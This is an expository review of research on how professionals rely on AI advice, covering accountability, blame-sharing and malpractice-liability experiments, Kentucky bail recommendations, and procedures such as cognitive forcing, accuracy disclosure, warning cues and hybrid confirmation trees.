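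People who must explain a decision tend to adopt their audience's view if they know it, because that takes less effort than working out their own. A radiologist who knows their manager favours an AI system may follow it to avoid an argument. If people learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend the decision. A radiologist asked to explain a report they have already signed may look for reasons why the AI was wrong. Careful thought can also make judgments worse, because people who expect to justify themselves sometimes give weight to irrelevant details.

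*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) describes an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Both errors are forms of automation bias, so in this study accountability improved how people used the aid, not just how much they used it.

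The result is less clear for professionals. In an earlier study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. The experimenter's instruction may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions every day. Pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and more careful pilots may simply feel more responsible.

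It also matters whether people have to justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In theory, process accountability should work better, because good decisions can turn out badly by chance, and fear of that may just make people anxious. Laboratory experiments in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) supported this.

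A ten-month forecasting tournament gave a different result. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for process shared more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters had many questions and learned the answers, so they could see which methods worked. A physician who rarely hears what happened to a patient would learn much less from being judged on outcomes.

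Neither of these studies involved AI advice. A rule that physicians must explain every departure from an AI's estimate looks like process accountability, but it requires no reasons for accepting the estimate. Accepting it then becomes the easier choice, even when it is wrong. Requiring reasons for either decision would avoid this.

Accountants regularly have to justify their numbers to others. Aghazadeh and colleagues' experiment gave tentative evidence that having to do so leads people to favour human advisers over algorithms. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave professional auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An auditor may find it harder to defend a correction to a client when the reasons for it are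 inside a computer model. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary the auditors' accountability.

Public officials also have to justify their decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no sign that Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They ran this test shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, so the officials may have been unusually alert to such errors. As with the auditors, the experiment did not compare officials who had to justify their decisions with officials who did not, so it cannot show whether accountability makes professionals better at using AI advice or only more cautious about it.

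## Do people follow AI advice to share the blame for a bad outcome?

An expert who has to answer for a decision may follow an AI's advice because they expect to be blamed less if the outcome is bad. This explanation needs separate evidence that observers blame people less for a bad outcome when they followed advice, and that people follow advice for that reason, since either can be true without the other. For example, a jury might be more lenient with a physician who followed an AI, even if the physician never thought about blame. A physician might also follow an AI for protection that a jury would not grant.

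### More advice on important judgments

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. They then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. Even experienced participants moved somewhat toward novices' advice, which Harvey and Fischer explain as a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer treat as evidence that people take advice to share responsibility.

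Both results have explanations other than sharing blame. Even a less accurate adviser can improve an estimate, so it can make sense to give a novice's advice some weight. People also usually give advice too little weight, and they may correct this when higher stakes make them try harder. A judge who already weighted advice correctly would have no reason to double the weight when more is at stake, because the best weight doesn't depend on the importance of the judgment.

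A better test would keep the stakes the same and vary whether the people who judge the outcome will know about the advice. Someone who wants to share the blame should follow the advice more when those people will know about it, while someone who only wants to be accurate should follow it equally in both cases.

### Blame after delegating to a person

Economists have tested both claims for delegation, in which someone hands over the whole decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one participant choose how to divide money among four people or leave the choice to a second participant. The options were an equal split and an unfair one that gave these two participants more and the other two less. The two who stood to lose could then punish either of the first two. Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating did shift responsibility to the delegate, and that this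 could be a strong motive to delegate.

People can shift blame even to a delegate with no real power. In Oexl and Grossman's *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair divisions. People who acted selfishly through this intermediary still received less punishment, and earned more, than those who acted selfishly themselves.

The effect could be weaker when an expert takes advice from an AI, because the expert still makes the final decision and nobody can punish the AI. The participants were also judging whether someone had been selfish, while a patient's family or a court usually judges whether someone made a careless mistake.

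### Physicians who reject an AI's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

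*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from German academic hospitals. The study included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table gives the average ratings.

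| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Three years later, the AI's support raised the rating by only 0.42 points among US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, but although the effect was in the same direction, it was about two-thirds smaller. The wording of the question also changed, so the drop doesn't prove that attitudes changed.

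When the AI recommended the standard dose, jurors rated physicians who followed it more favorably than those who rejected it (5.77 versus 3.87 in 2020, and 5.45 versus 4.74 in 2023). When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the difference was smaller in 2020 (5.09 versus 4.55), and the two ratings were statistically equivalent in all three later samples. Jurors' views therefore give physicians a strong reason to follow an AI mainly when it recommends what most physicians would do anyway.

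The German physicians were more lenient than the lay people. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the lay people, considered both the AI's advice and the standard of care. However, only the advice had a statistically clear effect in this sample. The result is useful because the participants were professionals, but they judged a fictional colleague, so it shows whom they would blame, not how they use AI themselves.

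Every version of the story included an AI, so the ratings can't show whether accepting the advice protects a physician or rejecting it puts one at risk. Either would produce the same gap. To find out, researchers need a group that judges a physician who had no AI.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues included such a group in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* As mock jurors, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

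The researchers told some participants that the AI had missed the abnormality too, and others that the AI had flagged it. They also told some participants either that 1% of the scans the AI had called clear contained an abnormality, or that 50% of its alarms were false. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
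| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it, 1% of clear results wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Flagged it, 50% of alarms false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had made the same mistake, jurors blamed the radiologist about as much as when there was no AI. The differences of 6.3 and 1.7 percentage points were not statistically significant. When the AI had been right, blame rose by 16.6 points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI is therefore safer than disagreeing, mainly because jurors penalise radiologists for being wrong when the AI was right. The AI's agreement seems to have protected the radiologist only when jurors also knew how rarely it missed a bleed.

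In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes. This fits the effect of the false-alarm rate, but fits the effect of the 1% rate less well, because jurors learn from that figure how reliable the AI is. They may have reasoned that an abnormality missed by such a good system must have been hard to see.

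A follow-up experiment tested whether jurors also care how the radiologist worked. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist looked at it first without the AI and then with it. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

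The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, although the two samples are separate. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. This explanation is odd because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors may instead have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had been more careful.

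In both experiments, participants responded individually to short written stories. Real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The participants also knew that harm had occurred. A radiologist who rightly rejects a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, so neither experiment measures what radiologists gain by overruling an AI correctly.

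### When following the AI is safer than being right

The juror experiments suggest why an expert might follow an AI against their better judgment. Suppose a physician disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question and is 70% likely to be right. A wrong answer harms the patient equally whether it came from the physician or the AI, but the physician receives 2 units of blame for wrongly following the AI and 10 for wrongly overruling it. Correctly overruling it earns 1 unit of credit. The table shows what happens in 100 such disagreements.

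| | Follows the AI | Overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 30 |
| Blame | 140 | 300 |
| Credit | 0 | 70 |
| Blame minus credit | 140 | 230 |

By following the AI, the physician more than doubles the number of wrong answers but ends up 90 units better off. This is overreliance, but better training in spotting errors would not help much, because the physician already knows that the AI is probably wrong.

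In general, overruling pays only if

own chance of being right > B / (B + b + c)

where B is the blame for wrongly overruling the AI, b is the blame for wrongly following it and c is the credit for rightly overruling it. Here the limit is 10/13, or 77%, whereas a physician who only wanted to be accurate would overrule the AI at anything above 50%. If the two kinds of mistake brought equal blame and there was no credit, the limit would also be 50%.

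The mock jurors' verdicts suggest a smaller distortion. They sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the radiologist had missed a bleed that the AI flagged, and 50% when both had missed it. If blame were proportional to those percentages, the limit would be 72.9/(72.9 + 50), or 59%. This estimate is rough because both percentages are for missed bleeds, while a radiologist who wrongly follows an AI's warning causes a false alarm, which may bring a different amount of blame.

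Following AI advice to share the blame does harm only when the expert's judgment is better than the AI's. The general practitioners who saw a cancer-risk algorithm probably gave it too little weight, so fear of blame might have made their estimates more accurate by moving them closer to the algorithm's. If a physician is 70% sure but right in only 40% of such disagreements, following the AI is more accurate and also lowers the risk of blame.

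### Kentucky bail judges

Researchers have to observe real decisions to find out whether professionals act on such incentives. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Judges decided by phone, within minutes, whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail before trial. A court officer could tell them whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. The officers calculated this risk with a points checklist, which is much simpler than what people now call AI.

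In June 2011, a new state law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

This change let Albright separate two ways a recommendation might affect judges' decisions. If a recommendation only gives judges information about a defendant's risk, it should have had no effect, because judges could already learn the risk level. If it also reduces the consequences judges face for mistakes, release without money bail should have become more common for the defendants it covered.

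In Albright's model, a judge compares the criticism expected from setting money bail with the criticism expected from releasing the defendant without it. Suppose money bail keeps 60% of defendants in jail and each detention brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, so setting money bail brings 0.6 units on average. If a defendant released without it commits a new offence or misses court, the judge receives 6 units. The judge will then require money from anyone whose risk is above 10%, because 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If the recommendation halves the 6 units to 3, the limit rises to 20%. The judge now releases defendants with risks between 10% and 20% without money bail, even though the judge's estimates of risk haven't changed.

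Albright compared defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by about 50% relative to its earlier rate. The law also required officers to mention the risk levels every time, which could explain some of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. This left an increase of 30% to 40% for moderate-risk defendants close to the high-risk cutoff.

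A second check covered only people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious, so judges learned nothing new from the risk level, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change professionals' decisions without giving them new information, but much weaker evidence that the judges were avoiding blame. Albright did not measure blame and supports that claim mainly with anecdotes. The judges might instead have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The recommendation also came from lawmakers, who can take responsibility in a way that a company's software cannot.

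Other evidence suggests that judges care about blame. Albright cites research in which judges set harsher bail after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges in US criminal courts use risk scores to manage their legitimacy. But concern about blame does not make judges follow every recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) notes that decision-makers often overrule algorithms. In its bail data, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

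It is also unclear whether the Kentucky judges relied too much on the recommendation. Before the law, they released only 32% of defendants without money bail, although the checklist put 90% at low or moderate risk. If fear of criticism had made them too harsh, a recommendation that reduced that fear may have improved their decisions. Whoever sets the score limit determines whether the recommendation favors more lenient or harsher decisions. Albright calculates that recommending release without money bail for scores below 4, instead of below 14, would have matched what judges were already doing.

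### Explanations and responsibility for car prices

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested whether people rely on an AI more when they hold it responsible for the result. They asked 200 online participants to decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which of the car's features had led to the AI's answer. Everyone then rated how well they understood the AI, how competent they thought it was and how responsible they held it for the outcome.

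On average, participants had 1.0 negative consultations, in which they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and 0.6 positive ones. Those who saw explanations felt they understood the AI better. People who felt they understood it better also held it more responsible and thought it more competent, and both views were associated with more negative consultations. Neither view predicted positive consultations in the researchers' model. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so lead people to accept its mistakes.

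The evidence for this chain is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, which were barely correlated with either responsibility (0.10) or negative consultations (0.105). With 200 people, both correlations could be due to chance. In the researchers' model, with trust and responsibility held constant, participants who felt they understood the AI better had fewer negative consultations, which would offset part of any harm.

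Negative consultations may also have affected the responsibility ratings, because participants gave those ratings after the task. They did so partly by saying whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)". Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI's could truthfully say that it had contributed a lot.

Even if responsibility did affect reliance, the experiment would not show that people were trying to share blame, because nobody was going to criticise them for misjudging the price of a car. Matschak and colleagues propose that people check an answer less carefully when they feel less responsible for it, just as people sometimes work less hard in a group than alone. People who want to share the blame may check the AI's answer carefully, see that it is probably wrong and follow it anyway. Making someone personally responsible should lead them to check more carefully,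 but it could also make them more likely to follow advice they doubt in order to share the blame.

### When relying on a machine attracts blame

Following an AI can also look like a failure to do one's job. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Medicine*, an interview study, physicians worried about legal risk if their assessments disagreed with an AI's recommendations. But one said that if a psychiatrist sat back and trusted the machine and the patient died, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Physicians with both worries could expect blame whether or not they followed the AI, so fear of blame would not necessarily lead them to follow it.

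People who obviously try to shift blame can end up with more of it. In *Shifting Blame?* (2018), an experiment on unfair divisions of money, decision-makers were punished more when a spokesperson announced the decision for them. Spokespersons were more likely than decision-makers to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and the people affected apparently saw this as an attempt to shift blame. A physician who tells a family that "the computer recommended it" might get a similar reaction, but the experiment involved only people.

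The juror experiments give little support for extra blame of this kind. Mock jurors did not blame radiologists more for sharing an AI's mistake than for making it alone, and physicians who followed an AI's unusual advice were rated about as well as those who rejected it, or better. But none of the stories described someone who had obviously stopped thinking and left the decision to the AI. Radiologists did benefit from doing a first reading without the AI, which suggests that jurors care about signs of independent judgment and might well punish its absence.

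Courts have decided too few cases to settle the question of liability. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, because using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. It cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

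## Which procedures improve the use of AI estimates?

A procedure that only makes people more sceptical will help the experts who follow an AI too closely but harm those who hardly use it. People need to get better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Someone who accepts everything an accurate AI recommends doesn't meet this definition, even if they do well.

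One simple measure of how well a person tells right advice from wrong is the share of right advice they accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. A warning that lowers both shares equally leaves the difference unchanged, and it makes the person less accurate if the AI is usually right.

### Committing to an answer first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. One such step for people using an AI is to record their own answer before they see the AI's.

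In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing steps and analysed the answers of 199 crowdworkers. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. The forcing steps were making a decision before seeing the suggestion, with the option to revise it afterwards, clicking a button to see the suggestion, and waiting 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion at once and some had no AI. The table shows how often participants removed the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two.

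| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Any forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The forcing steps recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But participants also seem to have used right suggestions less, so overall accuracy hardly changed. By these figures, a forcing step improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time (5/(5 + 19)). If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a forcing step would lower accuracy by two or three points.

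The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and has to wait 30 seconds for the AI's reading of each would spend 50 minutes a day waiting. Deciding first also takes time, because the expert has to work through every case unaided and then consider the AI's answer. Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, but not as more mentally demanding.

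Later results on forcing steps are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps helped least for people who don't enjoy demanding mental tasks. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing steps made automation bias worse in some studies. Evidence from medicine without AI is also mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals trained to recognise common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

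These differences may arise because thinking longer helps only people who know something useful about the question. Without AI, participants in the meal experiment found the right ingredient about four times as often as they would have by guessing. But people who can't judge a patient's risk of violence unaided may gain nothing from an extra minute of thought.

### Disclosing how accurate the AI is

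People who don't know how accurate an AI is may overestimate its accuracy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested whether telling people the AI's accuracy helps. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one told the truth. They guessed who was truthful in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch.

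The guesses came from GPT-4, which had picked the truthful contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of each participant's five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60%). Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants learned GPT-4's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Final accuracy, adviser's accuracy hidden | Final accuracy, adviser's accuracy disclosed |
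|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than participants' own guesses | Back to the level of their own guesses |
| 40% | No significant change | No improvement |
| 60% | Better than their own guesses | Better than their own guesses |

Disclosing the AI advisers' accuracy therefore undid the harm done by the weakest adviser without reducing the benefit of the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. Participants overestimated the weaker advisers' accuracy, which explains why they followed those advisers when accuracy was not disclosed. Their expectations of the best adviser were about right, so disclosure changed little.

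Participants could have gained more from the disclosure by avoiding the adviser's choice instead of returning to their own guesses. If an adviser is right only 20% of the time, each of the other two contestants has, on average, a 40% chance of being the right choice, so picking one of them is better than guessing at random among all three.

An accuracy figure helps people decide how much to trust an AI in general, but it can't help them find the cases the AI gets wrong. It can also mislead if it was measured on different cases. For example, researchers gave online workers an accuracy figure of 85% for an AI that was right 58% of the time on the workers' task.

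### A warning for each case

General training in AI doesn't seem to protect experts from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme. Flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. A later trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026), tested whether a warning next to each recommendation would help.

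The researchers randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. According to the trial's registration, participants needed at least 10 hours of training in using language models, including practice in evaluating their output. Each physician was to diagnose six vignettes in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. They could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the researchers had generated beforehand so that prompting skill would not affect the results. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

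The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw two cues:

- *An accuracy cue*, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.
- *A case-specific cue*, which gave a numerical rating of the recommendation and a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different companies.

The light was red if the three models' average confidence in a recommendation was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A low score from one model can be enough to trigger a warning. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy is 85% and the models' scores are 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red.

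Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to large. In the earlier trial, flawed recommendations lowered scores by 14.0 points after adjustment, so the cues may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

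The 7.6 points are an average over wrong and correct recommendations, so they don't show whether the physicians got better at telling the two apart. If the cues had no effect on the three vignettes with correct recommendations, they raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. But the cues might also have made physicians doubt correct advice. A loss of 5 points on the correct recommendations and a gain of about 20 on the wrong ones would give the same average.

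This matters for ordinary use, where far fewer than half of an AI's recommendations may be wrong. Suppose 5% are wrong. The cues would then raise the average score by a little under 1 point if they had no effect on scores for correct recommendations, but lower it by almost 4 points if they reduced those scores by 5 points. The registration lists a comparison between the different confidence signals as a secondary question, and the result could help decide between these possibilities.

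The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because the treatment group saw both. The coloured light probably mattered more, because only the light differed between vignettes. It in effect gave physicians a second opinion from two other companies' models and from GPT-5.1, which had produced the recommendations. The researchers had inserted the errors, and language models may find such errors fairly easily. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could then be orange or green when it should be red.

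### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Explanations are useful when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, if an AI advises against a drug because of a patient's kidney function and names the test result, a physician can look up that result in seconds. But if the AI calls a shadow on an X-ray malignant because of its irregular edge, the physician has to examine the shadow, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis.

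*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones, presumably because readers can look a source up.

When people can't check an explanation, it may persuade them whether it is right or wrong. Columbia DBMI describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians did not show this pattern. If these figures are percentage points, lay people would still gain overall if the AI was wrong in fewer than 38% of cases (13/(13 + 21)), but only because it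 was usually right, not because the explanations helped them notice its errors.

The form of the explanation also affects specialists' accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Their accuracy improved most when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. One guess at the reason is that a list gives radiologists less to check, whereas they can compare each step of an argument with the image and may find one that doesn't fit.

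### Letting a rule do the weighting

If experts find it hard to weight an AI's estimate correctly, a fixed rule can do it for them. The simplest rule is to have a computer average the AI's estimate with one the expert recorded before seeing it. Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists who read chest X-rays more accurate on average, but a statistical combination of their unaided reports with those predictions was more accurate than the AI alone.

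*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with an AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Experts can give the AI's estimate a fixed weight, but that weight doesn't change when the expert has information that the AI lacks, so this procedure suits cases in which that rarely happens.

For yes-or-no decisions, where two answers can't be averaged, Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

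Let p be the chance that a person is right and q the chance that the AI is. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases in which only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. The third covers cases in which only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With p = 80% and q = 85%, 1,000 cases divide as follows.

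| First person | AI | Cases | Second person needed? | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 | No | 680 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | Yes | 96 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | Yes | 136 | 34 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | No | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 290 | 912 | 88 |

The tree is right in 912 cases, compared with 800 for one person and 850 for the AI. It takes 1,290 human decisions. If two people judged each case instead, and a third decided whenever they disagreed, they would be right in 896 cases and would make 2,320 decisions. In this example, the tree is slightly more accurate and needs 44% fewer human decisions.

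The tree beats the AI alone only if the second person is right in more of the disagreements than the AI is. In the table, the AI is right in 170 of the 290 disagreements (59%) and the second person in 232 (80%). But people tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose the first person makes 90 of the AI's 150 errors instead of 30. The first person and the AI then disagree in only 170 cases, and the AI is right in 110 of them (65%). If the second person often repeats the first person's mistakes and is right in only half of the disagreements, the tree gets 825 cases right, fewer than the AI alone.

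This seems to happen with real judgments. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on forecasting, one on faked videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 percentage points (rearrests) to 10.4 (one of the skin cancer sets). It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset. In five of the six, people's answers were more strongly correlated with each other's than with the AI's, so the second person often couldn't correct the first.

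The tree therefore makes most sense where a person has to approve every decision, for legal or ethical reasons. European Union guidelines, for example, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI could replace the second reader, with a low threshold for calling a scan suspicious if a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. But the six datasets contain judgments that people made without knowing about the tree. A radiologist called in as the second person would know that the case was disputed, and might read it more carefully or defer to whichever reader they thought more reliable.

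### Separating the roles

Rajpurkar and Topol would give the AI and the radiologist different jobs, so that radiologists less often have to weigh an AI's diagnosis against their own. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

- *AI first*: the AI does the early work, such as collecting background from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images.
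- *Doctor first*: the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- *Case allocation*: the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest go to both.

A hospital could use different procedures for different tasks. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre might have the AI read first for overnight chest X-rays and the doctor read first when teaching junior radiologists.

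An AI can still mislead under these models. If it summarises a patient's records and leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist has no estimate to doubt and no reason to look for what is missing. Case allocation, the third model, depends on the AI identifying which cases it can handle. The calculation based on the chest X-ray experiment supports this model, but Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patients' outcomes.

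### Results with professionals

Most of the experiments on these procedures used crowdworkers or students. The table lists the main results with professionals.

| Procedure | Professionals | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Own diagnosis before the AI's | 19 veterinary radiologists | Accuracy 66% instead of 62% when the AI was wrong, 94% instead of 96% when it was right |
| Information on how the algorithm was developed and tested | 157 British GPs | No clear effect on how far they revised their estimates |
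| Accuracy cue and coloured light | 72 physicians in Pakistan | Diagnostic reasoning score 7.6 points higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning from a language model | 101 US radiologists | Largest gain in accuracy of the formats tested |
| Statistical combination of unaided reports with the AI's predictions | 227 radiologists | Chance of ranking a patient with an abnormality above one without it 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone |

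The radiologists in the last row never used the combined estimates, which researchers calculated afterwards. Few people took part in the experiment in the first row, so the differences there could be due to chance. If they are accurate, diagnosing first helps overall only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases (2/(2 + 4)). The AI in that experiment was wrong in about 6%.
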